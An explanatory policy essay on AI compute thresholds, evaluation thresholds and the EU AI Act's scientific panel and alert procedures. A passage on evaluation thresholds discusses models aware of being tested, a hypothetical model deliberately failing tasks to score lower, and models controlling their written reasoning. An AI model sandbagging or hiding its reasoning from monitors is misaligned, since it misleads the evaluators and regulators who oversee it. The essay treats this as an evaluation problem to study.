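# Binding and advisory expert bodies for AI thresholds and compute reporting

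## What thresholds, compute reports and expert opinions do

Laws on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models must define which models they cover. Legislators in the European Union and three US states have done this by setting thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers whose models exceed a threshold take on extra duties, such as assessing the model for severe risks and reporting serious incidents to a public authority. The thresholds stay fixed while developers train larger and larger models, so after a year or two someone has to decide whether they still cover the right models. Governments often ask expert committees to help with that decision. Laws differ considerably in what the experts may decide and how far the government must follow them.

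The question can come up early, as it did in the EU. The EU's AI Act has a stricter tier for general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products) with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong in that tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The duties for these models began to apply in August 2025. A month earlier, the independent experts who had drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with those duties, doubted the threshold. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they explained that they had assumed the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies, but estimates pointed to hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for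 the European Commission's research centre, recommended a threshold ten times higher.

In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April, the Commission had still not committed to changing it (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The threshold was still 10^25 in the law as it stood on 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*). Less than a week later, the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine companies under these rules (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

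It is unclear whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Erben and colleagues count better algorithms as a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same capability with less computation. As reasons to raise it, they note that a regulator can examine only so many models and that society may adapt to abilities that once looked dangerous. They suggest a review twice a year, and admit that their own recommendations would probably have been different if they had written a year earlier. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that lawmakers should also provide a way to replace the metric itself.

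### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one multiplication or addition. The similar term FLOPS means floating-point operations per second and describes how fast a chip or computer works.

Two figures are enough for a fair estimate of a language model's training compute. One is the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The other is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token the model first makes a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter. The training program then works out how to adjust every parameter, which costs about twice as much, or another four operations. This gives the rule

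training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade press. That is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under half of the 10^26 threshold that the US states use. The AI Act therefore presumes systemic risk for a model that California's law does not cover.

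A second method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed they reach in practice, which Erben and colleagues put at 20% to 60%. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of close to 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the chips would have needed a little over two months for the whole run.

Deciding which computation to count is harder than adding it up. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training on a finished model) along with the original run. Erben and colleagues would leave out abandoned experiments and the computation that another model spends on writing training text, although they concede that a recital of the AI Act suggests counting the latter. If a developer combines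 ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one, adding them up gives 10^26 FLOP. For practical reasons, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest, which gives 10^25, but they acknowledge that a developer could exploit this rule by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. Such choices can matter as much as the number in the law, and a committee may well have to advise on both.

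### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which extra legal duties apply to a model or its developer. California, New York and Illinois all use the same threshold, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

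| Jurisdiction | Compute threshold | Name for a model above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Duties apply since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California | 10^26 FLOP | Frontier model | Enacted September 2025, in force |
| New York | 10^26 FLOP | Frontier model | Signed December 2025, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
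| Illinois | 10^26 FLOP | Frontier model | Signed July 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The states' compute threshold is ten times the EU's, but at recent growth rates training compute increases that much in about a year and a half. Erben and colleagues cite figures showing that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. In mid-2026 only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the states may soon face the same question as the EU.

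The two figures also have different legal effects. In the EU, a model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong in the stricter tier. The Commission can also place a model below that line in the tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and the drafters of the Code's safety chapter want companies above the line to have a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption. In the states, the number is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP falls outside the law however capable it is.

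All four thresholds count only training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no regime that attaches duties to inference, the computation a model uses to answer a user, even though more inference can make a model more capable. How closely training compute tracks risk is disputed.

### Evaluation thresholds and compute reporting

An evaluation threshold is a test result or observed capability at which a duty, a restriction or further review applies. The AI Act contains one with no numerical cutoff. A model also enters the stricter tier if benchmarks and other technical tools show "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the Code of Practice, companies set their own "systemic risk tiers" and describe in advance which safeguards each tier would require. Illinois leaves large developers to define thresholds for dangerous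 capabilities in their safety frameworks.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a numerical threshold for detecting when AI is speeding up a company's own AI development. A company crosses it if its newest model was released at least three months after the previous one and improved on it at least five times as fast as a baseline rate. If the baseline is 10 points a year on some capability scale, a gain of 20 points in four months amounts to 60 points a year, or six times the baseline, so the company crosses the threshold. A company that released a new model every month, each 5 points better than the last, would improve just as fast but never cross, because its successive models would be only a month apart. A second version of the proposal covers such cases by comparing the newest model with one at least three months older.

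Compute reporting is a developer's duty to tell a public authority how much compute it has used or plans to use. In the EU, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the compute threshold or will meet it. The US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, required both developers and cloud companies with very large computing clusters to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the jurisdictions it compared, including the EU and the US, rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

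An expert committee needs these reports to say anything precise about where a threshold should be. Erben and colleagues did their work before the EU duty applied, and they say that much of their guidance comes from limited data and informal discussions with employees of AI companies.

### Six steps of legal force

The executive is the authority that takes the legal decision, such as the European Commission, a minister or an agency head. (Under a recent US order on a voluntary scheme for frontier models, it is the director of the National Security Agency, who determines the training compute for covered models.) An expert opinion can bind the executive to very different degrees, which form a scale from weakest to strongest:

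1. Advice on request: the executive may ask for an opinion and may disregard it.
2. Advice the executive must seek: it cannot decide before asking the experts, but it need not follow them.
3. Advice it must follow or explain: it can depart from the opinion only if it gives public reasons.
4. A proposal it may only accept, return or reject: the experts write the text, and the executive cannot substitute its own.
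5. A veto: the executive writes the decision, which takes effect only if the experts agree.
6. A decision by the experts themselves: their conclusion takes legal effect, with or without a power for someone else to override it.

Opinions at steps 1 and 2 are called advisory, and step 3 is a follow-or-explain duty. Opinions at steps 4 to 6 are called binding because the executive either must implement the experts' view or cannot act without it.

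Suppose a committee concludes that a threshold should rise from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, but the minister prefers to leave it unchanged. At steps 1 and 2, the threshold stays the same and the minister doesn't have to explain why. At step 3, it stays the same, but the minister must publish reasons. At step 4, the minister can reject the proposal but can't adopt a compromise of 3 × 10^25 unless the committee proposes it. The veto at step 5 doesn't help the committee here, because it can only block a change the minister wants to make. Only step 6 lets the committee raise the threshold against the minister's wishes, unless the law provides an override. Steps 4 and 5 therefore both favour the existing threshold, even if it is no longer appropriate.

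### Scientists and government representatives

An "expert committee" can be a body of scientists or a body of government representatives, and the two give quite different kinds of opinion. The EU's scientific panel is the first kind. Its 60 independent experts advise the Commission's AI Office, and the panel can also send the office a qualified alert, which is a formal, reasoned warning about a general-purpose model. The members took up their posts in June 2026 in a personal capacity, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, so their opinions carry only as much weight as their evidence and reasoning.

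The AI Board, by contrast, consists of representatives of the member states. Many of them know the subject well, but they state their government's position. The AI Act also has an advisory forum for outside interests, which belongs with neither group. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum recently elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial ones.

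France and Germany pressed to raise the 10^25 threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. A government's representative may properly argue from the interests of national companies, but a member of a scientific panel who did so would have a conflict of interest, even if they made the same recommendation.

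The type of EU measure also determines which kind of committee has a say. The Commission uses a delegated act to amend or supplement non-essential parts of a law, and either the European Parliament or the Council, where member-state governments sit, can block it by objecting. The Commission uses an implementing act to set uniform conditions for applying a law without changing its text. Committees of member-state representatives usually vote on the draft of an implementing act, under a system called comitology. Article 51 assigns changes in the compute threshold to delegated acts, so a new threshold needs no comitology vote, and governments can formally block it only afterwards, in the Council.

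## Which parts of a threshold are technical questions

A committee that recommends moving a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP has answered several questions at once, and only some of them are scientific. There are four:

1. What to measure. The candidates include training compute, test results and the size of the developer.
2. How to measure it. For compute, this means deciding which operations count. For a test, it means choosing the tasks and the help a model gets with them.
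3. Where to put the line on that scale.
4. How much risk to accept from models below the line, and how much cost to impose on developers above it.

Experts have most to offer on what to measure and how. How much risk to accept is a choice about other people's safety and money, so a legislature, or an executive that answers to one, should make it. Where to set the threshold depends on both kinds of judgement. Suppose a committee finds that raising the threshold tenfold would free 80 models from extra duties, and that two of them could probably help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Experts can estimate both numbers, but they have no special authority to say whether the savings for developers justify leaving those two models unchecked.

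If the executive asks only whether the threshold should change, the experts have to make that trade-off themselves, perhaps without noticing. It is better to ask them what each of several possible thresholds would catch and miss.

### Risk assessment and risk management

Regulators of chemicals and food have used a similar division for decades. In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, often called the Red Book. It defined "risk assessment" as estimating from the available facts how much a hazard harms people's health, and "risk management" as weighing the possible responses and choosing one, taking economic and political concerns into account. The four steps of an assessment were to find out whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm changes with the dose, how much of the substance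 people are exposed to, and how large the overall risk is. The council wanted agencies to keep assessment and management distinct, but advised against giving them to separate organisations.

The EU's general food law of 2002 set up the European Food Safety Authority to assess risks and left decisions to the Commission and other political institutions. These institutions must take the authority's opinions into account, but they may consider other legitimate factors and take precautions when the science is uncertain.

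For AI, the step that relates dose to harm is the weak one. Toxicologists can often plot harm against milligrams of a substance, but nobody has an equivalent curve for compute, measured in FLOP. The closest substitute is to estimate capability from compute and then harm from capability, and the second estimate is much less certain than the first.

In 1972, the physicist Alvin Weinberg argued that science cannot answer some questions that sound scientific, which he called "trans-scientific". His best-known example was the effect of very low doses of radiation. He calculated that researchers would need 8 billion mice to test directly whether a tiny dose raised the animals' mutation rate by half a per cent.

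Catastrophes caused by AI pose the same problem. If 100 comparable models each run for a year without a disaster, that record is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly risk of about 3% per model, which few people would accept. Experts therefore also have to rely on assumptions, and how cautious those should be is partly a question of values.

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientific advisers to US regulators, Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, found no fixed boundary between science and policy. Advisers and agencies negotiated it case by case, and whoever got a question classed as "scientific" gained influence over the answer. If she is right, a legislature can't simply give a committee the scientific questions about a threshold and keep the political ones, because people will dispute which questions are scientific.

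This is a good objection to treating experts as neutral, but a weaker one to dividing the work. The Red Book itself conceded that assessors must choose assumptions where data run out, for example when they infer effects in humans from experiments on animals. It recommended that agencies write guidelines for such choices in advance. An executive can do the same for AI by telling the committee which error it considers worse, missing a dangerous model or burdening a harmless one, and how sure it wants to be. The committee then applies those instructions and shows how its answer would change under different ones. The committee will still make some judgements of its own, particularly in choosing tests, but outsiders can see and challenge the larger ones.

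### How well compute tracks risk

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in 2024. More compute tends to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. Compute is also easy to quantify, and developers can estimate it before they start training. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler saw compute as a first filter for picking out the models a regulator should examine more closely. They thought other evidence should then determine what precautions each model needs. Kumar and Manning accept this argument in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), although their forecast shows how quickly the number of models above a threshold can grow.

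Sara Hooker, then head of research at the non-profit lab of the AI company Cohere, took the opposite view in the same year. She pointed out that small new models often outperform much larger old ones. Better training data and techniques that developers apply after the main training run, or while the model is answering, improve a model with little extra compute. The link between compute and risk was therefore uncertain and changing fast, and she expected the fixed thresholds of the time to fail. If governments used compute at all, she preferred thresholds that change as the field does, alongside other measures of risk.

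Events since then have mostly supported Hooker on the facts. GPT-5 was the most advanced model available when OpenAI released it in August 2025, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that it took less training compute than the company's earlier GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found it quicker to use a smaller model and spend more on post-training (the training that follows the initial run on large amounts of text). Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again, so the drop may not last.

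A more serious challenge came on 4 December 2026 from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, he disclosed that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some far less. They included models that advanced the frontier of AI capability. He added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute, and that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms. He expects this to continue as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

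If the figures are right, the 10^26 threshold that California, New York and Illinois use does not cover most of the year's models from one leading developer. McCandlish also blamed that threshold for leaving the incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models.

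Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, and outsiders cannot check the claim. The company also has an interest in which of its competitors the rules cover. But McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes its training is unusually efficient. A company that wanted lighter regulation would have had little reason to volunteer this.

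McCandlish's recommendation is the opposite of what Erben and colleagues told the Commission a year earlier. Newer evidence explains part of the difference, but Erben and colleagues also gave weight to how many models a regulator can handle, while McCandlish worried about capable models escaping the rules. A committee could agree on every fact about compute and still disagree about which concern matters more.

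Some risks have little to do with whether a model is at the frontier. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that California's threshold did not cover the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, those models were far easier to hijack or persuade to break their safety rules than similar American models. A lower compute threshold might happen to cover such models, but it would not distinguish them from safer models trained with similar compute.

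#### A rival measure: pretraining loss

If compute is a poor guide, lawmakers might measure something closer to capability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen before, and lower is better. Developers usually report its logarithm, the "loss", which for OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 in 2026. Pachocki argued that perplexity stays informative when ordinary tests have become too easy, and that it could support shared safety standards across companies.

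Loss takes account of better algorithms, which a count of operations ignores. But it describes a model before post-training, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, used the models' own scores to show how much that leaves out. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison, which sets the loss of four OpenAI models against their scores on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability:

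| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the figure. They could also respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores. He would combine several measures, including capability tests on the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and ongoing tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research.

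A model's loss is hard to compare across companies because, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it changes with the test text and with how the model divides text into tokens. A regulator would have to standardize both before a loss of 0.8 meant the same thing at two companies. That is clearly a job for technical experts. But no choice of measure is purely technical, because it also depends on what the law is meant to prevent. For example, a test of hacking ability is a good measure for a law about cyberattacks but nearly useless for one about biological weapons.

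### How many models a line will catch

Once a government has chosen compute as the measure, experts can help it see what each possible threshold would mean in practice. For example, in April 2025 Kumar and Manning forecast that there would be 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

They began with the total amount of computation devoted to AI, which they projected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a detailed projection of 3.4-fold growth and a historical trend of 6.3-fold growth, with three times as much weight on the projection. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments and running finished models.

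Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. The division was fairly stable between 2017 and 2023, with models within a factor of ten of the largest using around 90% of the compute. The largest model in 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25 of a total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP. In the forecast, they let the largest model's share vary between 5% and 50% of the yearly total. This share limits how many models of that size can be trained in a year, from at most two at 50% to at most 20 at 5%. They ran the forecast 1,000 times with different values and reported the median and the range that contained 90% of the results.

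| Compute threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. However, they had also used data from those years to build the forecast, which weakens the test. Their database lists only notable models and misses some smaller ones, so they consider their middle estimates too low. A given law also does not apply to every model in the forecast. Some will never reach the European market, for example, while companies that modify an existing model may take on duties of their own.

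Epoch AI's public list, which ends in mid-2025, contains 33 models that the group believes took at least 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI could not confidently rule out another 22. Kumar and Manning's middle estimates were 23 models by the end of 2024 and 45 by the end of 2025, so a count of 33 in mid-2025 is roughly consistent with their forecast.

The forecast for 10^26 looks less reliable. Only a handful of models had exceeded that threshold by mid-2026, and if most of Anthropic's models stay below it, the total of 24 expected by the end of the year is probably too high. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a separate forecast of about 30 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment and on how many companies train very large models.

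Even counting the models above a threshold today is hard, because many developers keep their compute secret. When they do, Epoch AI often estimates it from a model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the EU threshold, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. A committee without confidential reports from developers would make similar mistakes about individual models, even if its total count were roughly correct.

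Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every new model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. It would catch about 15 new models each year until 2028. For fixed thresholds, the difference between their middle estimates for 2027 and 2028 implies roughly 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028 and 34 above 10^26. An authority with the staff to examine 20 models a year could keep up only under the moving threshold.

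A threshold that rises with the training compute of the largest model stops covering some models that have become no safer. For example, a new model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be covered while the largest model is at 10^27, but an identical new model would not be covered once the largest reaches 10^28. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on facts, such as how well society has adapted to models of that size by then. It also depends on how many inspectors the government is willing to pay for, which no forecast can settle.

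### What an evaluation threshold must specify

Tests measure capability more directly than compute does, so they are the obvious second stage after a compute filter. An instruction to regulate models that "can carry out serious cyberattacks" is far too vague to apply, however. A usable evaluation threshold has to specify:

- the set of tasks, and whether developers may see them in advance;
- how much effort testers make to draw out the capability, including tools, extra training and the number of attempts;
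- the score at which a duty applies;
- a safety margin for abilities that the tests may have missed;
- the statistical confidence required, and who has to demonstrate it;
- the date or event that triggers a new test.

Technical experts should choose the tasks and the testing methods, and these choices can change the result more than the score itself does. A model with a 16% chance of completing a task on each attempt has a 58% chance of completing it at least once in five independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since some tasks are beyond a model's ability, but testers can still reach very different conclusions about the same system depending on whether they allow one attempt or five.

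How much confidence to require is a more political question. Suppose a law imposes extra duties on any model that can complete at least 20% of a certain kind of hacking task. Testers give a model 100 of these tasks and it completes 16. That score is below the threshold, but a different sample of 100 tasks would have given a somewhat different score. The usual statistical calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 24%, so the model's true success rate could easily be on either side of the threshold.

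Someone must now decide whether the developer or the authority has the burden of proof. If the developer has to show that the model is below 20%, the whole interval must be below 20%, which requires 12 successes or fewer. This model has more, so the extra duties apply. If the authority has to show that the model is above 20%, the whole interval must be above 20%, which requires at least 28 successes. This model has fewer, so the duties don't apply. Any score from 13 to 27 leads to opposite results under the two rules. Statisticians can calculate these numbers, but they can't say which rule is fairer, because that depends on how bad a successful cyberattack would be compared with an unnecessary burden on a company.

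A larger test reduces the problem. If the model had completed 64 of 400 tasks, which is the same 16%, the interval would run from about 13% to just under 20%, and the duties would not apply under either rule. But good tasks are expensive to write, and the executive may have to decide before anyone has written another 300. A safety margin is another way to deal with the uncertainty. With a margin of five percentage points, the duties would begin at a score of 15%, so they would apply to this model regardless of the interval.

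More tasks do not help if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. IT之家 reports that Kaplan raised this problem about Anthropic's own results. The company's larger recent models do better than its smaller ones on its automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better. The larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19. But Kaplan cautioned that models have also become more aware of being evaluated, which complicates the comparison.

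A good result is harder to interpret when the model is aware of the test, although awareness does not prove that the model changes its behaviour, and these scores concern conduct more than ability. In the hacking example, a model that could complete 20 tasks but deliberately failed four would score 16. With 10,000 tasks, the interval would be very narrow but would still understate the model's ability.

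Testers can look for signs of suspicion in the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. But Kaplan acknowledged that more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contains when asked to. A committee should therefore ask how often a model suspected a test, and whether it behaved differently when it did. The executive should again have a part in deciding how large a margin to add for the remaining doubt.

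### Who sets these lines now

Legislators chose the compute thresholds, but companies make most of the choices about evaluation thresholds. Companies that follow the EU Code of Practice define their own risk tiers and the criteria for judging a risk acceptable. The Code requires them to justify these criteria and include a safety margin, but it doesn't set a common figure for either. The Commission's AI Office can question a company's reasoning, but the company that profits from the model is the first to decide how much risk the public should bear.

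California's law, SB 53, has a similar gap. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but gives no probability at which such a risk becomes unacceptable. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill requires large developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage these risks, but sets no particular standards for what they disclose.

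There is a reasonable argument for leaving this to companies at first, since they have much of the expertise and a government that sets detailed standards too early may choose the wrong ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to defend California's approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and publish the evidence behind them, public bodies check that evidence, and lawmakers learn what to require later. The argument is stronger for testing methods, where companies know things that officials don't, than for the acceptable level of risk, where they have no such advantage.

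California may soon take back part of the decision. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that would have it set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. If lawmakers adopt these proposals, experts will have to turn the baseline standards into tasks, scores and margins, and the legislature will have to tell them how much risk the standards may leave.

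## The EU's scientific panel on AI, which advises and can raise alerts

The EU's scientific panel could help with tasks, scores and margins of this kind. The Commission's AI Office doesn't have to follow the panel's advice, but the panel can raise an issue without being asked. If the panel sends a qualified alert about a model, the office must decide whether to act.

The AI Act provides for the panel and lists its tasks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules and needed the member states' approval. Kai Zenner writes in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that governments used this leverage to obtain national quotas for the panel.

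### What the panel does and who runs it

Besides sending alerts, the panel helps develop tests of what models can do and advises on which models belong in the systemic-risk tier (Article 68 of the Act, reproduced at ai-act-law.eu). National authorities that check AI products on the market can also ask for its help. Members may not take instructions from anyone.

The Commission nevertheless controls much of the panel's organisation. The AI Office provides the secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, for which Erben and colleagues wrote their study of compute thresholds. The Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair on the members' recommendation. It can also appoint a rapporteur to lead the work on a task, and two contributors. The panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure.

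Members can start work on their own initiative, including an alert or an opinion that the 10^25 threshold should change. But the Commission pays only rapporteurs and contributors, and only for tasks the AI Office has requested. A member who spends three weeks documenting a dangerous model without such a request receives only travel expenses. Because members have other jobs, mostly at universities, this probably discourages the work that most needs independence.

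The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations without undue delay, unless this would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The Implementing Regulation does not define those interests, so the exception could be wide. Still, an opinion on the compute threshold should normally become public, even if the Commission dislikes it.

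### How a qualified alert works

Suppose a panel member finds evidence that a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP can help amateurs break into hospital networks. The model's training compute is below the EU threshold, so the law does not presume that it poses a systemic risk.

A panel member can draft an alert, alone or with colleagues. The European Commission's *Article 90* page gives two possible grounds, that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier. The panel needs a reason to suspect one of these but does not have to prove it. The alert must name a contact point at the company and set out the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

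The panel then votes on the draft. At least 31 of the 60 members, a majority of the full panel, must approve it, however many vote. If 30 members don't vote, the alert fails even if the other 30 all support it.

The panel's rules of procedure could considerably change how absences affect votes on alerts. The rules must cover voting by silence, in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing. An absent member in effect votes against an alert in an ordinary vote, but helps it pass under a silence procedure. The Implementing Regulation does not specify whether the panel may use silence for alerts. It requires the rules of procedure to be public, but the European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, does not include them.

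Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide what to do. It may ask for more information first, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel replies. For example, if the panel sends an alert on 1 March, the office asks a question on 12 March and the panel replies on 26 March, the deadline moves from 15 March to 9 April. The Implementing Regulation does not limit how many times the office can ask.

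The office can now close the alert or use its powers against the company to demand documents, evaluate the model, or request measures to reduce the risk. It must inform the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, before it starts using these powers, and must consult the Board before an evaluation, but neither duty gives the Board a veto. If the office goes ahead, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures.

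An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model, placing it in the systemic-risk tier by decision. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the training dataset and the number of registered users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The company can ask for a reassessment only after six months and only for new reasons.

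The Act is inconsistent about which alerts lead to designation. The European Commission's *Article 52* page mentions only alerts about a concrete risk, but Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, which reproduces the Act's explanation of the system, describes alerts as a way to point out models that may belong in the tier. This probably matters little, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative. Still, a panel that wants a designation would be wise to cite both grounds.

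The panel can use an alert to bring a dangerous model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold into the stricter tier, but it has no formal way to remove a harmless model that exceeds the threshold. The company must argue that such a model poses no systemic risk, although the AI Office may ask the panel for its opinion.

### How the panel asks for company information

A convincing alert may require evidence that only the company has, such as its internal test results. The panel can't demand this evidence itself, but under the Act the Commission may request it from the company if the panel makes a well-supported case (European Commission, *Article 91*).

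Only a member the secretariat has appointed as rapporteur for a task can make that case, and at least a third of the panel, or 20 of 60 members, must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to judge whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. As with an alert, the two weeks begin only when the request is complete.

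If the request passes this test, the office "may" prepare a decision for the Commission to send to the company. It doesn't have to, so even a justified request may never reach the company. Once the Commission sends a request, the company must answer. A company that ignores it or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

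The AI Office shows the company's reply only to the rapporteur and the two contributors, for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use the reply only for the stated purpose and explain how they will protect it. The office can still refuse access if it foresees a security or confidentiality problem.

These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they may make alerts harder to issue. An alert needs 31 votes, and only three members may see the company's evidence. At least 28 votes must therefore come from members who have to rely on whatever those three can tell them, and some may reasonably hesitate to accuse a company on that basis.

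Members who begin an alert on their own also need an appointed rapporteur to request information, and the Implementing Regulation does not oblige the Commission to appoint one. Without one, the panel in the hospital example might have to decide from public tests and its own experiments.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can give individual panel members much closer access to a model by appointing them to evaluate it on the Commission's behalf. They could test the model through an API (an interface that lets other software use it) or examine its source code. The detailed rules for such evaluations entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

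### When the AI Office must explain itself

If the AI Office refuses an information request as unnecessary or disproportionate, it must give the panel its reasons. It must also give reasons to a national authority when it turns down that authority's request for expert help. But neither the Implementing Regulation nor Article 90 of the AI Act requires the Office to explain why it closes a qualified alert. Article 90 allows the Commission to act on an alert but doesn't require it to answer the panel.

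The AI Board may not find out how the office handled an alert. The office must regularly report to the Board on the panel's information requests and how it handled them. For alerts, it must inform the Board only of the measures it takes, so it need not report an alert it closes without taking any. The office could therefore dismiss an alert that all 60 members had approved without explaining why to anyone, but it would have to justify refusing a request for a single document that 20 members supported.

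Some secrecy may be justified, because an explanation could reveal confidential information or warn a company about an ongoing investigation. But the office could give its reasons to the panel in confidence, since every member has signed a declaration of confidentiality.

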